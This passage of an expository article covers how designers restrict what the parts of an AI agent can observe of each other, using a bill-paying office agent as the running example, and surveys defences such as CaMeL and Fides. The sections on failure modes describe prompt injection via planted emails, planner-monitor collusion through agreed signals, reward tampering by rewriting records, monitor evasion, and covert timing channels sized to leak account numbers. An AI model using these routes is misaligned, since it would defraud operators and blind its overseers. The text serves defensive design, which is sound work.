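# Restricting what the components of an AI agent can observe about each other

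## The parts of an AI agent and what passes between them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM) pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web search, a file system or a bank's payment service. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agent also has other components, which are parts with their own inputs and outputs. The planner is the model that decides which action comes next, and a memory holds notes from earlier work. Many agents also have a monitor, which inspects the planner's behaviour and can flag or block it. In training or testing, a scorer grades the agent's work.

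These components affect each other through channels. A channel is any path by which one component's behaviour can affect what another sees. Engineers can narrow or close channels, for instance by keeping the scorer's code away from the planner, or strangers' emails away from the model that is allowed to make payments. They hope that components that see less of each other will have fewer ways to cooperate against their operator, tamper with their own score or evade inspection. Whether this succeeds, and how much it reduces the agent's useful work, depends on which channel the engineers close and on what has gone wrong.

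### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, which Bolin calls the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. The harness carries out any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

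The model only produces text requesting an action, such as opening a file or moving money, and the harness carries it out. The harness also applies most of the restrictions that designers impose. It can refuse a request, send it to a monitor first, or remove part of the result before the model reads it.

Everything the model learns during a task arrives as text in the same growing prompt, and tool results stay there for every later step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold. Willison counts the current conversation as short-term memory and expects long-term memory to be added through tools that let the model save notes and look them up later.

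The transcript is the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The reasoning, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called the chain of thought. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. A monitor built into that harness could read only the summary, so a widely used product already limits what one component can observe about another.

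A monitor can be a small program with fixed rules or a second model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a mode of its coding agent in which a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, approves or blocks commands in place of the user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from other countries, recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out.

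Scorers, too, can be code, models or sometimes people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between two things a scorer can read: the transcript and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A scorer that reads only the transcript is partly grading the agent's own account of what it did.

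### An office agent and its channels

Suppose a firm uses an agent to handle its bills. The agent reads suppliers' emails, remembers past invoices and pays new ones through the firm's bank. A monitor checks each payment before the bank receives it. The agent's developer trained the planner on simulated emails and a simulated bank, and a scorer awarded points for paying invoices correctly and on time. Each channel has a direction, so one can draw it as an arrow, or directed edge.

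| Edge | What passes along it |
|---|---|
| email → planner | text written by suppliers, or by anyone else who has the address |
| memory → planner | past invoices, bank details, the planner's earlier notes |
| planner → memory | new notes and changes to old ones |
| planner → payment tool | payee, account, amount, reference line |
| payment tool → planner | confirmation or error message |
| planner → monitor | the proposed payment and a short reason; in some designs the transcript as well |
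| monitor → payment tool | release or block |
| monitor → planner | notice of a block, perhaps with an explanation |
| planner → scorer (training) | the transcript |
| payment tool → scorer (training) | the ledger of payments made |
| memory → scorer (training) | the invoice records against which the scorer checks the ledger |
| scorer → planner (training) | the reward |

The many channels between an agent's parts make private data harder to protect. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that when language models only answered questions, a filter on the answer could protect this data. An agent can also leak it through its queries, the results it handles, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and what it writes to memory.

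Information can also pass along several edges in sequence. For example, a supplier's email gives a new bank account number, the planner saves it, and a month later the planner pays that account with no suspicious email in its prompt. Anthropic expects this kind of problem to grow as agents keep more state between sessions, because an agent reloads a planted instruction every time it starts.

By design, the table has no edge from email to monitor. Text in an email cannot mislead a monitor that never reads it, but such a monitor has to rely on the planner's account of what the email contained. If the designers fix this by giving the monitor the transcript, it also receives the emails in the transcript, so their text can reach it through the planner and mislead it.

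The edge from scorer to planner carries information through training, since the planner never reads a message from the scorer. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned reward, so over many invoices the model learns what the scorer rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows in its diagrams of how agents decide that an agent that can't see the reward function still gets information about it from past rewards. Hiding the scorer's code therefore reduces what the planner can learn about the scorer, but doesn't eliminate it.

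Their diagrams, called causal influence diagrams, also give a precise reading of what an edge list can establish. An arrow into a decision, which they call an information link, marks something the agent knows when it decides. Other arrows mark causal influence. If no directed path leads from X to Y, then Y cannot depend on X. If a path does exist, Y may depend on X or may not. So one can use a diagram to rule a danger out, never to show that it is present, and the ruling-out is only as good as the drawing. A shared log file that nobody drew would defeat it, and in several cases in 2026 isolated agents did find ways to communicate. (Security researchers call the complete absence of influence noninterference.)

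### Reading, changing and acting

Designers can restrict three things about a component: what it may read, what it may change inside the system, and what it may do in the world. For the office agent's planner, these could be reading the invoice records, correcting them, and sending money. Removing one of these permissions does not remove the others. A planner that cannot send money can still write a false account number into the records, and a clerk may later pay that account. If the planner can read the records and send money but cannot change the records, it can still send money to the wrong place. The principle of least privilege, that each component should get only the access its task requires, applies to all three kinds of permission.

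Published schemes divide an agent's capabilities differently. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent should have at most two of them in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The office agent has all three, so under Meta's rule it should not pay anyone unsupervised. The rule treats changing state and communicating externally as one property, which is reasonable when the worry is theft by an outsider. The two need to be separated when the worry is tampering with scores or records, because an agent that cannot communicate externally can still falsify the evidence about its own work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre addresses this by advising operators to isolate agents in enclaves with no write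 access to logs.

Limiting what the planner may change also protects what the monitor reads, because anything that can write to a log controls part of what the log's readers see.

### Four ways to fail

Collusion is cooperation between components or agents against the purpose for which someone set them up. In the office, the planner might put a certain phrase in the reference line, and the monitor might release any payment that carries it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, turn the idea into a quantity. Let F measure how well the whole system does its intended job, x* the choices all agents make in normal operation, and x′ the choices when a coalition of at least two agents picks its own part and the rest keep to a baseline. The coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

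F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, with Δ greater than zero.

If the office normally pays 100 invoices correctly and the planner and monitor together reduce that to 94, the shortfall is 6. Used alone, the formula would also count two components as colluding when they are merely bad at their jobs. Nakamura and colleagues pair it with a model that judges the agents' messages, partly because agents may plan to collude and then not do it.

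Components can collude without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) borrows from economics the distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not. It adds that the decisions of AI systems can become correlated through a common cause. For example, a planner and a monitor built on the same model may both overlook the same kind of bad invoice. If that shared leniency lets the pair work against the firm, the problem will not be visible in the edge list.

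Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into two kinds. In one, reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing the function itself. For example, if the office scorer counts an invoice as correct whenever the amount matches, the planner can earn points by paying bills for goods that never arrived.

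Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering, the other half, into influence on the reward function itself and influence on the information it receives. The planner would do the first by editing the scoring program so that late payments earned full marks. It would do the second by rewriting the invoice records to match payments it had already got wrong. The table shows a path for this, planner → memory → scorer, which ends in reward. Removing the planner's permission to change those records removes the path, however capable the planner is. Reward gaming would still be possible, because it uses the edge payment tool → scorer, which the scorer needs to do its job.

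Monitor evasion is behaviour that keeps a monitor from seeing or correctly judging what an agent did. The office planner evades its monitor if it leaves a supplier's change of bank account out of the reason it submits with a payment. Evasion misleads the monitor, whereas in collusion the monitor cooperates with the planner, so the remedies differ. A misled monitor needs to see more of the planner, but every extra connection between a planner and a colluding monitor gives them another way to pass signals. Training can also produce evasion. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, caution that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. In the office, using the verdicts this way would mean adding an edge from the monitor to the scorer.

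### Where the trouble comes from

A bank's ledger doesn't show who or what caused a payment to go to the wrong account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a case like this, in which several agents with narrow duties approve an incorrect payment and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component was at fault.

The first is an outside attacker who plants text. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent reads data and wrongly treats part of it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The injection is indirect because the applicant has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes. Databases once had a similar weakness, which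 engineers fixed by making the software keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and emails as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. In the office, a fake supplier writes that all outstanding invoices should be paid to a new account, and the planner, which has the right to pay, sends the money there.

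The second is a component that makes a mistake without hiding anything or benefiting anyone. For example, the planner might misread 1,400 as 14,000 or treat a quotation as an invoice.

The third is a component that pursues an unintended goal, possibly without anything like malice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre imagines an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require restarts. A planner whose training rewarded prompt payment could learn to treat the monitor's questions as delays to avoid.

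Shah and colleagues sort risks similarly, by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI system, and in mistakes there is none. Anthropic lists user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers, which puts errors and unintended goals together under model misbehaviour. For restrictions on observation, it is better to separate errors from unintended goals, because a capable planner with the wrong goal may adapt to a restriction, as an attacker does, while an error does not. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

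The same restriction can thus work well against one source and badly against another. Suppose the planner no longer reads emails and receives only a supplier's name, an amount and a date that another component has extracted. An attacker's paragraph of instructions can no longer reach the planner, but the change has no effect on a planner with an unintended goal. Errors may become more common, because the planner can no longer notice that the "invoice" was a quotation. Hiding the scorer's files works against a planner that would edit them but does nothing about the fake supplier. Meta designed its rule against prompt injection and says it is not sufficient protection against an agent's mistakes.

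Text from a single source can reach the agent through more than one connection. In an exercise that Anthropic ran on its own staff, a researcher sent an employee a prompt with a harmful instruction among ordinary ones, and the employee pasted it into the agent. Defences that look for text that conflicts with the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had entered the text.

The effectiveness of limits on what an agent can reach depends less on what causes a failure. Anthropic gives the example of a password or key that never enters the agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment where its code runs. No user, attacker or model can steal it from there. For the office agent, a similar limit would be a bank that accepts payments only to approved accounts and only up to a fixed sum. This would stop the fake supplier, the misread 14,000 and the wayward planner, provided the sum is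 low enough and the planner cannot add accounts to the approved list. It would not stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice, whatever the cause.

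## Least privilege, capabilities and information flow

Most of the theory behind restricting an agent's components dates from the 1960s to the 1980s, when many customers shared one large machine and did not trust each other's programs. Its concepts are easy to confuse. Some concern how much access a program gets, some how a system records that access, and others where information goes after a program has legitimately read it.

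### How much access a component gets

The principle of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. They argued that giving each program only the access its job requires limits the damage from an accident, reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect each other, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

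Two of their other principles matter for agents. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that several users share, because anything shared is a potential path for information. A memory used by both the office agent's planner and its monitor is one such path. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so the harness has to check the tenth payment as carefully as the first.

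Least privilege does not specify how the system should record permissions or what a component may do with the data it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings of possible trouble in a design.

### Naming a file and having the right to use it

One way to record permissions is an access control list, which attaches to each object the names of those who may use it. Another is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object named on it. (The word here does not refer to what a model can do.) In the 1960s, some designers of shared computers gave each computation a list of capabilities and let it use only what was on the list.

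*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why the difference matters with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff let it write to any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the billing file's name. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

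Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a particular file. Extra checks were a poor remedy. The compiler could not refuse every file in the directory, because some users might have legitimate reasons to use files there, and a list of forbidden names would need changing whenever someone added a sensitive file. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

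The compiler's permission is an example of ambient authority, which a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without presenting a specific capability. In Hardy's preferred design, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and gives the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to pass, so knowing the file's name isn't enough to make the compiler write to it. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describes a way to do this with ordinary operating-system features. A small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which then needs no ambient authority.

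If the office planner logs in to the bank with the firm's password, it is in the same position as the compiler. The password lets it pay any account, including one named in a fraudulent email. When the purchasing department approves an order for 1,400, its software could instead issue a capability, a token that permits one payment of that sum to that supplier's account. A fake supplier can put any account number in an email but cannot create a token for it.

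Capabilities help less when the deputy is unreliable. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so with two separate tokens it would use each for its proper purpose. A language model with tokens for twenty suppliers chooses among them based on text, so an injected email could cause it to pay one supplier early and another late. Preventing this requires controlling the information flow that influences the choice. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different. It also formally defines when a program is free of confused-deputy attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data should not influence trusted data.

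### Programs that pass on what they read

Permissions of either kind do little to stop a program from passing on data it is allowed to read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Wrong answers would leave the customer with evidence, but there will usually be no sign if the program secretly sends the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer.

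Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read from, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are needed for the service to work, like the bill the program's owner receives, but a program can encode data in them. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the slowdown. In the office agent, the memory is a storage channel, the reference line on a payment is a legitimate one, and the time a component takes to answer is a covert one.

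Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson considered this rule "quite impractical" because it would also forbid routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. The alternative is to confine every untrusted program that a confined program calls, and to let the customer determine everything that enters the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from published prices.

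Full enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry and accepting the leak that remains. For example, suitably restricting the form of the bill reduces its leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", though removing the leak altogether is much harder. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

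### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control follows the data instead of the program. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore where its contents go next. In Denning's model every object has a security class, and A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. An operator, ⊕, combines classes. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ, it may store the result in b only if

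class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning shows that under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This bound, given by ⊕, is the least restrictive class into which information from both may flow. In a system with medical and financial records, for example, data that combines the two may flow only into objects cleared for both.

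Suppose each item in the office agent example has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a list of permitted readers. Ana runs accounts, Ben does purchasing and Carla runs payroll.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| invoice record | trusted | Ana, Ben |
| supplier's email | untrusted | Ana, Ben, the supplier |
| payroll file | trusted | Ana, Carla |
| payment drafted from the invoice record and the email | untrusted | Ana, Ben |
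| budget computed from the invoice record and the payroll file | trusted | Ana |

The drafted payment is untrusted because a stranger's text influenced it, even though its other inputs came from the firm's own records. Only Ana may read the budget, because only she may read both of its sources. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of permitted readers for two sources, only readers in both sets (R₁ ∩ R₂) may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both sources are.

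Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this to agents. Each piece of data the agent takes in has labels. The software combines these as the agent works, and a policy engine checks them before each tool call. In one example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not authorised to see the figures, has sent a separate message. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not reply to Marco without asking. The labels prevent an accidental leak without relying on the model's judgement.

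Labels become a problem as they accumulate. ADEPT, an early system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, gave all output the highest classification it had encountered during the run. Microsoft's experimental version of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, similarly keeps one label for the whole prompt and updates it with each tool result. If the office agent did this, one outside email would make all its later payments untrusted, including those it would have made without the email. Some agent designs keep untrusted text out of the planner's prompt for this reason.

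Information can also flow without anyone copying it. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow and applies the same rule to it as to copying. In the office, if an email persuades the planner to withhold a payment, the absence of the payment reveals something about the email. Denning's model deliberately leaves out covert channels.

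### What noninterference requires

Labels are a means of enforcement, and noninterference is a precise statement of a result that they can enforce. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine to which users give commands. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from a group of users G. Let wᵤ be what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ if

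wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In other words, G′ sees exactly what it would have seen if G had done nothing. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user. If the file doesn't exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to that user that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone does.

The users in this definition can also be programs. If the suppliers are G and the bank is G′, the bank must receive the same payments whether or not any supplier has ever sent an email. That would rule out every injected payment, but also every payment made in response to an emailed invoice. The firm could reasonably require noninterference between suppliers' emails and the monthly payroll, which should be unrelated, but not between those emails and its payments to suppliers.

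For a single program with a hidden input x and other inputs z, the condition is f(x₀, z) = f(x₁, z) for all x₀, x₁ and z. A Purdue University lecture, *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, notes that a monitor cannot enforce this by watching a program run, because the definition compares runs on different inputs. Label systems can still guarantee it, but they refuse some harmless programs. One of the lecture's examples is a function that returns y + y if x is positive and 2 × y otherwise. The output never depends on x, but Denning's rule for implicit flows would still give it x's label.

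### Random systems and counting bits

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one can't test for interference by comparing two outputs. Checking whether an observer can rule out any value of the hidden input isn't enough either. In the Purdue lecture's example, a file returns the correct letter 99.9% of the time and a random letter otherwise. The reader can't rule out any letter, but is nearly certain which one is correct.

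The definition therefore has to use probabilities. Let X be the hidden input, Z the other inputs and Y the observer's view. Noninterference now means that the hidden input doesn't change the probability of any view:

P(Y = y | X = x₀, Z = z) = P(Y = y | X = x₁, Z = z) for all y, x₀, x₁ and z.

With Z fixed, this is equivalent to zero mutual information between X and Y, however likely the different values of X are. Mutual information is

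I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the observer's uncertainty about X in bits before seeing Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If all 26 letters are equally likely, the lecture's file reveals about 4.68 of the 4.70 bits in each letter.

Designers often can't reduce the mutual information to zero, but they can limit it, so that I(X; Y) ≤ k. If the observer can receive only N different views, the mutual information can't exceed log₂ N bits, however the sender encodes its message. This bound quantifies Lampson's suggestion of limiting a channel's capacity.

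Suppose a separate component reads the suppliers' emails and can send the planner only one of eight replies, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "credit note". Each reply carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten replies carry at most 30 bits. That is less than four characters of text at eight bits each, too little for most injected instructions. A British sort code and account number total 14 digits, or about 46.5 bits, so ten replies cannot encode an account number chosen by the attacker. Microsoft recommends a technique of this kind, constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a fixed form.

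However, the number of bits in a message does not limit its consequences. If two components have agreed that "reminder" means "approve this", one bit is enough to release a payment of any size. Models could set up such signals between themselves, and counting bits would not reveal this. If an attacker's account is already one of eight in the firm's records, three bits are enough to select it.

Small secrets are also easier to transmit than new instructions. If the agent answers outsiders with one of eight replies, each reply can carry three bits, so seven replies are enough to reveal any six-digit passcode, which contains just under 20 bits.

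The count must also include everything the receiver can observe. If the planner can distinguish four delays before a reply arrives, there are 32 combinations of reply and delay, or five bits per reply. Ten replies then carry up to 50 bits, enough for the sort code and account number.

### Deliberate exceptions

Most useful systems have to release something that depends on restricted data. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one, and the office agent reveals something about the firm's records when it tells a supplier that payment will arrive on Friday. Noninterference forbids both disclosures, so systems allow them through declassification, which is a deliberate, limited exception to the rule.

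Attackers can also exploit exceptions. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a work chat lets the agent widen a message's readership without asking the user only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. Otherwise, the agent may post if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the message, and it must ask the user if some are not. Microsoft calls this robust declassification. An injected instruction can still trigger a request for approval, and the user then has to notice that something is wrong.

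According to the Purdue lecture, writing these exceptions is also too much work for programmers, especially in large programs, and many of the decisions belong to the users anyway. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states that a release policy describes what an agent may disclose but does not identify what an injection has added.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either agent reads anything untrusted, and the same monitor allows or denies every tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent counts as relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

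A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same things but observes a difference when the user's secrets are σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in the other. For every such pair of runs of the real agent, Dongol requires the reference agent to have a pair that starts from the same memory and trusted inputs and leaks the same σ₁ and σ₂. The attacker's emails to the reference agent may differ from those the real agent received.

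That freedom matters in Dongol's example of a user, Alice, who lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. Noninterference and a simple rule against obeying injections would both count this as a violation. Relative security allows it, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injection also extracts a password-reset code, the agent violates relative security, since no email would make the reference agent send the code.

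Dongol also proves that every plan is relatively secure if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the model obeys it at a time fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, an injection may be able to call them first. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, to check the proofs and the verdicts on 25 small example agents.

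The office agent could not use this defence without changes, because it would lose the payment tool when it opened its first invoice. Under the definition, this loss does not make the agent less secure, since the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denies everything would also be perfectly secure, so Dongol advises testing separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

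A tool can stay available if the user approves the exact message or payment. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves only the use of the sending tool, and an injected call uses up her approval to send private data before her reply goes out. If she approves the exact text instead, only that text can be sent. This still leaves a covert channel in Lampson's sense. An attacker who can time the agent's messages may learn whether the private data matches the approved text, because if they match, the injected call sends that text a step early.

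Relative security also ignores how much a leak reveals. Suppose the agent's task is to tell outsiders whether they have guessed a four-digit code. If all codes are equally likely, one guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. An injection that makes the agent send the whole code reveals 13.3 bits, but the agent is still relatively secure, because for any two codes there is some guess that would distinguish them. For cases where this matters, Dongol offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, which does not let the reference agent's attacker choose a different guess for each pair of secrets.

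The framework covers only leaks, so it excludes injections that make an agent act without disclosing anything. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent for comparison. The office agent falls outside the framework on both counts, since an injection could make it pay a fake supplier without revealing any secret, and its planner decides each step after reading the latest email.

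## Planners that never read untrusted data

The office agent's planner reads each supplier's email before deciding what to do, so anyone who can email the firm can influence its payments. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to remove that influence by giving the emails to a second model that cannot act. Their designs differ mainly in how much the planner may learn about an email's contents, and this largely determines which tasks the agent can still finish.

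### Two models with a program between them

Willison (2023) proposed the basic split between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models, carries out the tool calls and stores the results.

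Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and get a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2 and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model outputs "Your latest email, summarised: VAR2", and the controller replaces VAR2 with the summary on Ana's screen. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools.

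Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model may sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, and the controller may pass the category on after checking that it belongs to the set. Later designs use this exception much more.

Willison published no measurements and called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, so it would not have helped the employee who pasted a harmful prompt into the agent in Anthropic's exercise.

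### Plans written as code

The split also leaves a gap that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, and some meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address when it extracts Bob's. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

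The DeepMind team's design, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from. Before any model reads untrusted data, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from others carries their history. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a policy, which allows or denies the call. In Bob's case, the policy could allow the document to go to a known address and have the interpreter ask the user about any other.

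CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning", and its designers call the tags capabilities. The tags are closer to Denning's labels than to Hardy's tokens, because holding a tagged value doesn't in itself give a program the right to do anything.

The quarantined model only has to extract information, so it can be smaller than the planner and could run on the user's own computer. In that case the company that hosts the planner would see the user's request but none of the private documents.

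However, someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the choice of Python. Python variables can change type as a program runs, errors can redirect the program, and code can inspect and modify itself. These features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

ACE, by Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), also plans before it executes. It checks how information would flow through a plan and, like CaMeL, does not let the planner revise the plan after untrusted data arrives.

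### Hiding only what would restrict the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time. Fides labels each field of a tool result separately. If a field is less trusted than the planner's prompt, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible, so the planner might see an email's date but not its text.

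The planner can learn about a hidden field in two ways. It can open the variable, but the whole prompt then counts as untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question, restrict the form of the answer, and open only the answer. In one example, the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads this one bit. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without opening it.

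Fides records the form of an answer in the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but block free text from the same source. Ordinary code checks the policy before each call.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack) and attacks planted in the data that tools return. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against Fides with its policies switched on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could still open an untrusted variable and continue. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed between 70% and 99% of the tasks in each setting, but Fides completed only between 41% and 59%. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a better model, raised Fides's result on the travel tasks from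 41% to 68%.

Costa and colleagues guarantee protection only against direct flows of secret data, because they consider noninterference too restrictive for useful agents. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data behind those choices.

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a 2025 design by Kim, Choi and Lee, also splits the agent into a trusted and an untrusted part and hides untrusted values from the trusted part by default. If the trusted part does read one, PFI treats that part's later actions as possible misuse of its privileges and either refuses them or asks the user.

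### Letting numbers and choices through

An agent that fixes bugs has to know what the bug is, and the bug report may come from a stranger. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send the planner only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has checked. The model can't send free text. They built three agents this way and attacked each with and without the restriction.

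| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce the agents' performance when a few numbers or choices could express what the planner needed. The shopping agent's quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The planner receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews, so a single hostile reviewer has little effect. The meeting agent's planner receives a list of time slots.

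Bugs are harder to describe in this form. The quarantined model sends the bug's category, an estimate of the repair's size, and the files and line numbers of suspicious code. A separate planner model, which sees this information but not the report, explores the code and writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one and returns only its number. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop from 68.3% to 45.0% to the planner no longer getting the explanations in the original reports.

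Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain an instruction. This is convincing for a score between 0 and 10, which carries about 3.5 bits, but less so for a whole number of any size. A 500-digit number can encode about 200 characters of text, which a model might decode. They limit the length of lists for this reason, and limiting the range of each number would prevent the same problem.

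### Three models and a budget

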